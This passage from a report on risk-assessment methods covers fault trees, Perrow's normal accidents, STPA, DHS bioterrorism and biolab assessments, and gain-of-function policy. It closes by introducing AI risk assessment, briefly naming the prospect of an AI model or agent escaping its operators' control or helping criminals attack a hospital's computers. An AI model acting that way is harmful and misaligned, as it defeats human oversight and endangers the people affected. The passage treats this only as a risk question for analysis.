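The ranking of risks led to a repair in pressurised-water reactors. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt in these reactors was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. The problem had been addressed at the affected reactors by 1978. The NRC was slower to act on the loss of all alternating-current power and did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

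A ranking can still be right if all the figures behind it are wrong by about the same factor, as with the industry losses in the IIM. The total matters for deciding whether to build the plant or how close to a city to put it.

NASA gave up ranking individual risks because it distrusted estimates of the overall risk. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* recounts that during the Apollo programme General Electric calculated a less than 5% chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely. This proved far too pessimistic, as six of the seven attempted landings succeeded and all seven crews returned. The estimate strengthened NASA's preference for relying on careful design instead of quantitative risk analysis, which left the Shuttle's managers without a good list of its most dangerous parts.

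It is less clear that a PRA would have ranked the right parts highest. When Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the early risk without the knowledge gained from the two accidents, the figure before Challenger's last flight fell by four-fifths. Most of that drop came from two hazards: hot gas leaking past the rubber seals in the boosters, and debris striking the Shuttle during launch. A manager who followed a ranking made without that knowledge would have spent the safety budget mainly on the remaining fifth of the risk. Engineers had seen seal damage on earlier flights, and better use of those warnings might have corrected the ranking. But officials had taken the safe returns as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

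### The experience behind the numbers

Both fields had advantages that a new technology lacks. Rasmussen could draw on failure records for pumps and valves that industry had used for decades. The NRC's 1990 study added more than 15 years of research and operating data, and found the plants safer than he had. Without such records, analysts can still use a fault tree to show how failures would combine, but they have to guess the probabilities. Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts in this position state the limits of their knowledge and calculate only upper or lower bounds, if anything.

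A safety record also becomes less informative when the design changes. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank, more debris struck the spacecraft, which raised total risk by about 80% according to the retrospective analysis. Dozens of safe flights with the old foam provided no evidence about the new foam. Software that its makers replace every few months would have this problem constantly.

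The number of similar units also matters. Rocket makers launched 4,378 vehicles between 1957 and 1999 and lost 390 of them, enough to plot how failure rates fall with experience. Benjamin and colleagues use such curves to derive a margin for risks that nobody has yet noticed or taken seriously. For a new system with unfamiliar technology, a tight schedule and low priority on safety, they suggest adding four times the calculated risk, so that one in 1,000 becomes one in 200. In the most extreme cases, they would add up to nine times the calculated risk.

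This is a sensible correction for another rocket. For a different kind of technology, the multiplier is a guess, because it assumes that analysts have found about as large a share of the dangers as rocket engineers usually do. The curves also show risk halving after about 40 flights, because engineers examined each failure and removed its cause. The Thor rocket failed in five out of ten launches in its first year. Its makers replaced the unreliable parts, and the Delta rocket that followed began without most of those faults.

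## Accidents in which no component fails

The makers of the Thor rocket reduced its risk by replacing the parts that had failed, but in some accidents no part fails, so there is nothing to replace. Suppose the owner of the chemical tank fits a leak detector that closes the water valve if the flow doubles, and the control system runs both cooling pumps at once on very hot days. On the first such day, running both pumps doubles the flow, so the detector closes the valve and the tank overheats, even though the pumps, the detector and the valve all worked as specified.

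An engineer who examined these parts one by one would have approved them all, which is the usual objection to methods that decompose a system. Safety is an emergent property, meaning a property of the whole system that depends on how the parts interact. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a note on an aviation example, replies that an analyst can count the interface between two parts as a part, then list and examine it like any other.

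The reply is sound in principle. An analyst who thinks of the leak detector can add it to the fault tree, but thinking of it is the difficult part. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the overheated tank involves a group of three, the two pumps and the detector. Nobody can examine every group, so analysts need a way to decide which ones to examine.

### Perrow's argument

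The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems no amount of looking for hazards would be enough to prevent accidents. He wrote a paper on the organizational side of the Three Mile Island accident for the President's Commission that investigated it, and published his view in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and later in a book.

1. Small failures are unavoidable in any large system.
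2. In some systems they can combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. Perrow calls this interactive complexity.
3. Some of these systems also leave no time or slack in which to stop the trouble from spreading. He calls this tight coupling.
4. Further safeguards add parts and connections, and so create new ways for failures to combine.
5. Such systems will therefore have serious accidents whatever their safeguards.

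Three Mile Island is a good example of what Perrow called a "normal accident". A stuck valve, a misleading indicator and a blocked backup supply were each manageable, but together they gave the operators a false picture of the reactor. Because parts did fail there, normal accidents are a different class from the overheated tank, where none did. In both classes, a list of single failures would not have revealed the danger.

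A system must be both complex and tightly coupled to be dangerous in Perrow's sense. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for people who work on patient safety, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it starts. In his book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow contrasts a dam with a university. A dam is tightly coupled, so one failed component brings down others. A university is complex, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision.

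Good examples support Perrow's claim that safeguards can cause accidents. Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. A leak detector that causes an accident is another example. But these examples don't show that safeguards make systems more dangerous overall, because a safeguard can create one new danger while removing several old ones. NASA's retrospective estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk fell sharply after each disaster, once engineers had changed the design.

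Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable is also weaker than it sounds, because any system with a constant chance of disaster above zero will have one if it runs for long enough. With 400 reactors, a rate of one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years means one every 12.5 years on average, while a rate of one in a million means one every 2,500 years. A core melt is inevitable at either rate, and Perrow's argument does not show which rate to expect.

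### Organizations with few accidents

*Book Review*, an online review of Perrow's book, describes another difficulty he raised, which is that an organization suited to handling complexity will tend to handle tight coupling badly, and vice versa. Operators of a complex system must be able to act promptly on their own judgement, because nobody can write instructions for an unforeseen problem. But a tightly coupled system needs central control, because one operator's action affects everyone else's work.

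Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to manage both in aircraft carrier operations, air traffic control and nuclear power. They called them high-reliability organizations. A carrier's flight deck normally runs by rank and procedure, but when the pace rises, authority passes to whoever knows most, and a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing. The crews train constantly and treat small errors as warnings.

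This directly answers Perrow's dilemma, since it describes people switching between central and local control as conditions change. It is less convincing as evidence that good organization prevents disasters, because the researchers chose organizations with good records. Those records could be luck, and other organizations may have had the same habits and worse luck.

A follower of Perrow could reply that a carrier is less tightly coupled than a reactor, because a pilot who misses a landing can usually circle and try again. But coupling is hard to measure. Critics, including the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, complain that Perrow placed technologies on his chart by judgement and gave no procedure for scoring them. If people judge how complex a system is by its accident record, no evidence could count against the theory.

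The complaint applies more to complexity than to coupling. Analysts can measure coupling, at least roughly, as the time between the first sign of trouble and irreversible harm. The model of accidental nuclear war, for example, compares the minutes leaders have to decide with the minutes staff need to explain an alarm. Complexity has no such natural unit. Counting connections doesn't measure it, because what matters is how many of them people have failed to understand.

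### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers a way to search for dangerous interactions. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she describes safety as a matter of control. People, software and organizations give commands to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate. Control can be inadequate because a part breaks, or because whoever gives the commands has a false picture of the system. The leak detector's designer assumed that a high flow meant a burst pipe, which was untrue on a hot day.

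Her method of analysis is called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), and its standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) lists four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. The presumed loss of Mars Polar Lander illustrates each step.

NASA lost contact with the lander as it arrived at Mars in December 1999. It sent no data during its descent, so the cause is an inference from later tests. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt probably made their touchdown sensors give a brief false signal. The software stored this signal. At about 40 metres it began to act on the sensor data, found a record of a touchdown, and stopped the engines. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres a second, and gravity on Mars is 3.7 metres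 per second squared, so it would have hit the ground at

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

This is about nine times the planned landing speed of 2.4 metres per second. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce false signals, but the written software requirements didn't mention this. The legs, sensors and software all met their specifications.

An STPA starts with the losses that matter, here the destruction of the lander, and the hazards that lead to them. These hazards include the lander reaching the ground too fast and tipping over after landing.

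The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram showing which people or components command which others and what information they get back. The software commands the engines and receives data from a radar and from sensors in the legs. It also keeps a record of whether the lander is down. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides on Leveson's approach, calls this kind of record a process model and notes that accidents often happen when it is incorrect.

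The third step tests every command in four ways. For the command to stop the engines, the results are as follows.

| Test | Danger |
|---|---|
| Not given | The engines keep running on the ground and may tip the lander over |
| Given wrongly | The engines stop in mid-air and the lander falls |
| Mistimed | The engines stop just before touchdown, or too long after it |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | None for a single shutdown, but a command for a burst of thrust could end too early or too late |

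Finally, the analyst asks how each dangerous case could arise. The software might stop the engines in mid-air because it has recorded a landing that has not happened. That record comes from the leg sensors, so the analyst next asks what besides a landing could trigger them, and an engineer who knows about the jolt can answer. The remedy is to make the software discard any sensor signal from before the final descent.

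A search for broken sensors could have increased the risk. It would naturally lead to a rule that a signal from any one of the three legs stops the engines, so that one dead sensor does no harm. But if each leg has, say, a 30% chance of storing a false signal, the chance that at least one does so and stops the engines is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Ishimatsu (2010), in *Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using Stpa*, writes that software usually contributes to accidents by giving an unsafe command or omitting a necessary one, not by wearing out or breaking. Ishimatsu's example is the premature shutdown of descent engines.

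In the talk *Application of STAMP/STPA to Automatic Control System in Safety Analysis*, Michiura, an engineer at Japan Manned Space Systems, warns that the four tests have a blind spot when analysts apply them to complicated automatic systems. One likely gap is combinations of commands, since two commands that are safe alone can be dangerous together. Testing 20 commands one at a time takes 80 tests, but those commands also form 190 pairs.

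### Trials against older methods

The obvious way to judge STPA is to apply it and an older method to the same system. *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, 2014) does this for a Japanese cargo spacecraft. It reports that STPA found every hazardous scenario in the existing fault tree analysis, as well as causes that the fault tree analysis lacked. The comparison may favor STPA, because Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook, were on the team, and because a second analysis has an advantage if the analysts can read the first.

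*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes how the American nuclear regulator tried the method with its own staff. Fifty-nine people took part in seminars and workshops, which included exercises on real control systems. They did not know that each system contained flaws that professional teams had overlooked. All the groups found real flaws, and teams of about four or more produced the most consistent results.

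This shows that newcomers can learn STPA and use it to find real problems, but it is not a fair comparison with older methods. Suppose two methods each independently find 70% of all flaws. If an organizer tests the second method only on flaws that the first one missed, the second will score 70% and the first zero, although they are equally good. A fair trial would also have had some groups analyze the same systems with an older method. Thomas ran the sessions himself, and participants said that access to an expert facilitator was important.

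Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared the methods directly in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group worked on three systems (a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning), using STPA on one, fault trees on another, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the third. In FMEA, analysts list how each component could fail and what would follow. The students had two hours for each analysis. The table gives averages for the safety requirements they wrote.

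| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of types covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The first column adds up to 100% because it divides one pool of reports among the methods. It does not show what share of the real hazards each method found. Three equally productive methods would have scored 33% each, however many real hazards they found. STPA led FMEA by about 36% on this count, but by only about 10% per minute of work. The groups worked as teams, so each method's score comes from three sessions. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also based their list of types partly on Leveson's classification, which may favour her method.

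In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), one author applied STPA to a car's collision avoidance system, and another applied FMEA without seeing the first author's results. Both methods found the same 13 hazards, STPA found nine others, and FMEA found a different eight. STPA described causes in more detail, especially errors in communication between parts, but it missed the possibility of an attacker impersonating a measuring device, which FMEA found. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods gave similar results.

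The capture-recapture formula, which biologists use to estimate fish populations, gives 22 × 21 ÷ 13, or about 36 hazards in all, compared with the 30 that the two analysts found together. The true number is probably higher, since both analysts would tend to notice the more obvious hazards. With only one analyst per method, the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had five in research.

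The least favourable result for STPA comes from *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025), which analysed a backup system that tops up the water over spent fuel at the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland. The plant's existing risk model contained 40 ways for components to fail and four operator errors. STPA found them all and described the human errors more fully. For example, an operator may follow the wrong procedure and draw water from an empty tank, or open the right valves while there is air in the pipe, which wrecks the pump. Koivisto still judged the benefit too small to justify the extra time, though he notes that the system is simple and has no automatic control. This makes it a hard test for STPA, which its supporters would expect to do best on software.

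Both studies that involved STPA's developers favoured it. The other three gave mixed results, ranging from a clear lead over FMEA among the students to a gain at Loviisa that was too small to justify the time. Five studies of such different systems are too few to show whether the developers' involvement made a difference. The evidence for using STPA alongside an older method is stronger than for replacing one, because each method missed a good deal in the collision avoidance trial.

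### Two ways to organize the search

Like STPA, hierarchical holographic modelling (HHM) covers people and organizations as well as machines. An analyst using HHM starts with viewpoints on the system and asks what could go wrong under each, whereas one using STPA starts with a few losses and works out which commands could lead to them.

Finding a fault with HHM depends on somebody having thought of the right box, while an analyst using STPA can reach the same fault by following a rule. In the HHM of the Pentagon's software purchases, the analyst looks for mistranslated needs because there is a box for turning needs into requirements. In an STPA, the analyst would diagram the purchaser's instructions to the contractor, look for the information that should come back from users, and find hardly any.

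The rule applies only to what is in the diagram. An attacker or an earthquake gives no commands within the system, so it enters an STPA only if the analyst thinks of it when looking for causes. The HHM in the Virginia road study had head-topics for deliberate attack and natural events. An organization could sensibly use HHM to decide which losses and controllers to include in the diagram, and then use STPA to work through the controllers' commands.

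Haimes's later models come closer to STPA. Analysts use them to look for states that two subsystems share. The stored touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander was such a state, because unfolding the legs could change it and the engine control relied on it. A table of shared states might have exposed the flaw, but only if someone had listed a single item in the software's memory as a state.

### Doing without probabilities

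STPA produces scenarios and safety requirements, but no probabilities. The main argument for omitting them is that a design flaw, unlike wear in a pump, does not cause failures at random. Every copy of the lander's software had the flaw, and the same signals would have caused a crash every time. Engineers have no failure rate for a mistake they have not found, and an invented figure may persuade a manager that the danger is negligible. If they find the mistake and can correct it with a few lines of code, they do not need a probability.

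Correcting flaws is not always so cheap. Koivisto points out that STPA produces many scenarios even for a simple system and treats them all as equally important. The owner of a plant built in the 1960s cannot remove them all and has to decide which to pay for. He also argues that the important result of a probabilistic assessment is often its ranking of components, not the accident frequency. The objection about software is also weaker here, because once engineers know of a flaw, they can test how often the conditions that trigger it arise, as they could have done by unfolding the lander's legs many times.

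Probabilities therefore matter most for known dangers that are expensive to remove. A designer at an early stage needs them less than the owner of a finished plant does.

Some analysts add a crude priority score to STPA instead, but this can give the worst cases a low priority. In the collision avoidance trial, the FMEA analyst scored each hazard from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores. A failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The hazard from an attacker scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, the lowest of all 21 hazards, despite having the maximum severity score. The lowest likelihood category is as coarse as the one in a risk matrix.

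A better combination is to add the unsafe commands that STPA finds to a fault tree as events. Staff at the American regulator told Thomas and colleagues that STPA could improve probabilistic models in this way, by showing how one cause might defeat several safeguards. The analyst can then calculate which commands matter most under a range of assumed probabilities, and spend money first on those that rank near the top across the whole range.

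## Risk studies of bioterrorism and dangerous pathogens

Fault trees and STPA deal mainly with accidents. Terrorist attacks are deliberate, so analysts who apply PRA to them have to represent people's decisions. In 2004 a presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. According to the National Research Council, which reviews scientific questions for the US government, DHS completed its first assessment in January 2006 and asked the council to examine its methods.

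### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The Department of Homeland Security based its method for assessing biological threats on reactor safety studies, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 National Academies report. The method used an event tree with 17 stages. At 12 of them the attacker made a choice, such as which of 28 biological agents to use, and at the other five the authorities had a chance to stop or detect the attack.

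Experts estimated probabilities for the branches at each stage. The analysts treated each agent separately, with 1,184 scenarios for one agent and 192,928 for another. They used other models to estimate deaths. The main product was a ranking of the 28 agents by expected deaths.

The National Research Council recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until the department corrected it. One of the technical faults was that experts had to give a range of possible probabilities for each branch, which the reviewers considered unnecessary. If an expert thinks a step is equally likely to have a 10% or a 30% chance of success, the result for a single attack is the same as if the expert had simply said 20%. Using the average gives the wrong result only when the same uncertainty affects several steps. For example, if two steps are equally likely to both have a 10% chance or both have a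 30% chance, they will both succeed 5% of the time, but using 20% for each step gives 4%.

The department also divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, so that the published risks added up to 1, and did not report the total. Suppose agent A accounts for 60% of the risk and agent B for 40%. These shares would be the same whether the two agents caused ten expected deaths a year or ten thousand, so a treatment that halved both risks would not change them. If a treatment eliminated A's risk, B's share would rise to 100%, although B was no more dangerous than before. In a reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) said that the White House staff who used the assessment wanted relative risks, and that restoring the absolute figures would take only the "push of a button".

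The reviewers also complained that DHS's model of how infections spread needed data that did not exist. DHS replied that the reviewers had examined a proposal for the 2008 edition, and that the 2006 edition had used this type of model only for the six contagious agents. But contagious agents are the ones that could cause a pandemic, so missing data matter most for them.

The most serious objection was to the 12 stages that represent attackers' choices. The reviewers wrote that the probability of such a choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Five of them made the same case in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that experts using this method before 11 September 2001 would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these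 by the number of deaths would have made the risk seem insignificant.

This criticism applies only partly to event trees. A tree that divides one attack among a thousand targets gives each target a small probability, but those probabilities still add up to the total probability of an attack. The analyst misses the risk only by considering scenarios one at a time. A more basic problem is that the probabilities can change once the defender acts on them.

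### Attackers who respond to defences

Suppose that an attack would cause a loss of 100 in one city or 60 in another, and that experts give the first city an 80% chance of being the target. The expected loss from an attack is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. The defender has the resources to cut the loss in one city by 90%. If the probabilities stay fixed, protecting the first city lowers the expected loss to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20, a reduction of 78%. But an attacker who sees the defences will choose the second city, where the loss is still 60, so the actual reduction is only 35%.

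The alternative is to work out what the attacker would do. If the defender spends a share s of the budget on the first city, and protection rises in proportion to spending, the losses are

first city: 100 × (1 − 0.9s)

second city: 60 × (1 − 0.9(1 − s))

The attacker chooses the city with the larger loss, so the defender does best by making the two losses equal. They are equal, at about 41, when s is about 0.65. An analyst who kept the 80% figure would reject this division of the budget, because 41 looks twice as bad as 20.

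The calculation is a small version of one of the three replacement models that the council's reviewers proposed. In their "tri-level" model, the defender invests, the attacker observes the investments and responds, and the defender then uses those investments to limit the damage. In their "bioterrorism decision model", the attacker picks the option that best serves his aims at each stage where he acts, while matters outside his control remain uncertain. The third is a game-theoretic model in which the consequences of each pair of attacker and defender choices vary at random.

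Secrecy about defences does not remove the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker with two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 for only one of the plans, or to 200,000 for each of them. The attacker wants only to succeed and may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan would work. Their figures give the following expected deaths.

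| What the attacker can find out | Defend against A | Defend against B | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who can find out nothing will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can discover that B would fail, he will switch to A, and defending against both becomes the better choice. Because the defender may not know which row of the table applies, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which here means choosing the defence with the lowest expected deaths in its worst row, namely the defence against both plans.

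They also claim, contrary to their own figures, that the risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because he sometimes learns that neither would work and gives up. Such an attacker strikes 72% of the time and always succeeds, while an attacker who knows nothing always strikes but succeeds only 60% of the time.

A risk analysis may make its own predictions wrong if attackers can read it. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who sees experts' ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. He avoids the two ranked most likely, since the defender may be ready for them, and the two ranked least likely, since these may not work. He chooses the middle one, so any ranking the experts produce will be wrong.

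Cox had earlier criticised the usual formula for terrorism risk, which multiplies the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the resulting loss. One of his objections was that the formula ignores correlations among the three. For example, if a site is weakly guarded on half of all days, and an attack would succeed 90% of the time on those days and 10% of the time on the rest, the average chance of success is 50%. But an attacker who waits for a weakly guarded day will succeed 90% of the time.

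### The defence of probabilities

DHS denied that it had treated terrorists like a natural hazard. It said that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the estimates already allowed for an intelligent adversary. The department had also polled other risk analysts, apparently including Haimes and Garrick, who are named in a list attached to its reply. It concluded that assigning probabilities to terrorists' decisions was, at worst, open to scientific debate. Barry Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox were answering, argued that all probabilities, in terrorism as in engineering, depend on the analyst's current knowledge.

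This argument supports using what terrorists want to forecast the chance of an attack next year under the present defences. But it doesn't justify using the same probabilities to choose between defences, because each option needs its own set. The expert who gave the first city an 80% chance of attack would also have to estimate the chance for a protected city. If the government could adopt or reject each of ten defences, there would be 1,024 combinations to consider.

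In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox report that Ezell also complained they had merely "repackaged" limits he had already acknowledged. They replied that asking analysts to consider what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" if the terrorists know something the analysts don't. They refer to an invented record of two types of attack.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
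|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with type B than with type A. Type B has the lower overall success rate only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts, so a defender who sees only the totals will conclude that type A is the greater danger. If stronger defences against A pushed everyone to B, and each group kept its success rate with B, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. The example is extreme, and the elite group's 91% success rate with type B rests on only 11 attacks, which it may have attempted only in unusually good conditions. Still, the example shows that an accurate record can lead a defender to choose the wrong defence.

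DHS was more persuasive when it criticised the replacements. It objected that they assume an attacker knows which choices would cause the most harm, which the government's own models cannot always predict even after a decade of work. A realistic model would need to include the harm terrorists expect to cause, and there is even less evidence about that than about their actions.

Even so, the assumption sets a useful upper limit on losses. With the budget split between the two cities, an attacker who misjudges the losses still cannot cause more than about 41. But a government that prepares for the most capable attacker may neglect cruder attacks that are much more likely.

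DHS later promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt all "credible" and substantiated recommendations. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in the 2008 edition would have altered the reviewers' judgement of the method.

### An animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

A laboratory accident involves no adversary, so PRA ought to suit it better. DHS planned to build the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to study diseases such as foot-and-mouth, which spreads quickly among cattle and pigs. Congress withheld the construction money until outside experts had reviewed the department's risk assessment. Their review, the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010), found "several major shortcomings".

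The department's figures implied a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and infect animals outside the laboratory during its 50-year life. WATTAgNet's *National Research Council Questions Safety of Proposed Biocontainment Lab in Kansas* puts the economic harm at $9 billion or more. The department's revised assessment put the chance of an accidental release over 50 years at about 0.11%, or one in 46,000 a year, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012).

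A 70% chance over 50 years is about one in 42 a year, so the estimate had fallen by a factor of about 1,100. The earlier figure is for an outbreak and the later one for a release. Because some releases cause no outbreak, the fall would be even larger if both figures were for outbreaks.

Part of the fall in estimated risk reflects upgrades to the building's design, including its resistance to tornadoes, as KCUR's *NBAF's Real Risk Still Anyone's Guess* reports. The analysts also had more complete plans and used more conventional methods, which the reviewers praised. But the National Research Council found that some of the estimates rested on "questionable and inappropriate assumptions". Greg Baecher, who chaired the review, told reporters that these assumptions had made the probabilities of a release artificially low.

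Simple arithmetic supports his doubts. The new total covers 142 possible events, including tornadoes and earthquakes, so if it is right, the average event causes a release about once in 6.5 million years. A stronger building also cannot explain the whole drop unless it reduced almost every source of risk. If a source that made up 1% of the original risk had stayed the same, the total could not have fallen by more than a factor of 100. The rest of the drop must mean that the first estimate was too high, the second was too low, or both.

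With a loss of $9 billion, the expected loss over 50 years is about $6.3 billion on the first estimate and $10 million on the second. Ord and colleagues' correction for faulty analysis gives a result between the two. If there is a 5% chance that the second assessment is unsound, and the risk over 50 years would be 10% in that case, the overall risk is about 0.6%, more than five times the department's figure.

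### Gain-of-function research

An escape could be far worse if the pathogen spread among people. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or strengthens an existing one, and critics fear it could produce a virus capable of starting a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised on the design of an independent study of the risks and benefits (NSABB 2016), which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific carried out.

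*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes a study with three parts: a quantitative assessment of accidents, a partly quantitative assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits. Casagrande's team measured how risk changes when laboratories study modified pathogens instead of natural ones.

A simplified formula shows the advantage of a comparison. For one laboratory,

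expected deaths a year = λ × e × t × D

where λ is the number of workers infected in a year, e is the chance that an infected worker carries the disease outside, t is the chance that it then causes a pandemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. There are few good data on λ and e. But if a modified strain and a natural one are equally likely to infect workers and leave the building, λ and e cancel out, and the ratio of the two risks is

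(t × D for the modified strain) ÷ (t × D for the natural strain)

The ratio is easier to estimate than the risk itself, but it is not enough to judge whether the research is acceptable, since ten times a negligible risk may still be negligible. The ratio is also meaningless if the natural strain cannot spread among people, because that strain's t is then close to zero and the ratio is enormous even if the modified strain poses little danger.

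An absolute estimate requires all four inputs, and moderate disagreements about each input can produce a huge disagreement about the result. The figures in the table are invented.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Infected workers per laboratory per year (λ) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that the infection leaves the laboratory (e) | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that it then causes a pandemic (t) | 5% | 50% |
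| Deaths in a pandemic (D) | 1 million | 100 million |

The chance of a pandemic is one in two million per laboratory per year with the low figures and one in 2,000 with the high ones. Expected deaths range from 0.5 to 50,000 a year. If two analysts differed by a factor of ten on each of the first three inputs, their estimates of the probability would differ by a factor of a thousand.

The value of t depends heavily on R, the average number of people each case infects. A standard model assumes that the number infected by each case follows a geometric distribution. In this model, a single case starts a lasting outbreak with probability 1 − 1/R if R is above 1, and the disease dies out if R is 1 or less. The probability is therefore zero when R is 0.9, 9% when R is 1.1, and 50% when R is 2. Researchers cannot ethically measure R for a modified virus by infecting people, so they must infer it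 from animals and related strains. Laboratories could reduce the uncertainty about λ and e much more easily, by recording their accidents and infections consistently.

The study was also hard for outsiders to check. Klotz (2015) notes in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, so he limited himself to the chapter on accidents.

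### What US policy now requires

In May and June 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued notices to carry out an executive order on biological safety. One concerned ending or suspending dangerous gain-of-function research, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A full policy followed on 20 July 2026.

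The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Research counts as dangerous if it could seriously damage society and it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. A project that could have one of the seven outcomes may still receive funding, but only after several steps.

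1. The researcher decides whether the project might qualify and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a review committee at the institution complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying for funds.
3. If an agency is considering the project, they complete a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
4. An independent national body reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
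5. If the project goes ahead, the institution's committee checks the plan at least once a year.

Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes the policy as a shift from a list of named pathogens to a broader, risk-based approach. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Infectious disease and biosafety experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

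The policy does not require a numerical estimate or specify a method for producing one. Federal agencies must issue more detailed guidance within 120 days (by mid-November 2026) according to one passage, and within 180 days (by mid-January 2027) according to another.

Much will depend on how the threshold for review is interpreted. A project meets it if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if the outcome is possible but "highly unlikely". This spares reviewers from examining every far-fetched possibility, but small risks add up, as they do for the scenarios that RFRM filters out. If 1,000 projects each have a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous strain, each researcher could reasonably call the outcome highly unlikely, yet the chance that at least one project produces such a strain is about 63%. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the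 projects that researchers declare harmless each year. Audits could catch researchers who misjudged their own projects, but they would find no errors in this example because every researcher applied the rule correctly.

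## Applying the methods to advanced AI

The American pathogen policy requires a risk assessment but doesn't specify how to produce one, and developers of advanced AI are in a similar position. Their main products are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, and agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks. Before releasing either, a developer has to judge whether it could, for example, escape its operators' control or help criminals attack a hospital's computers.

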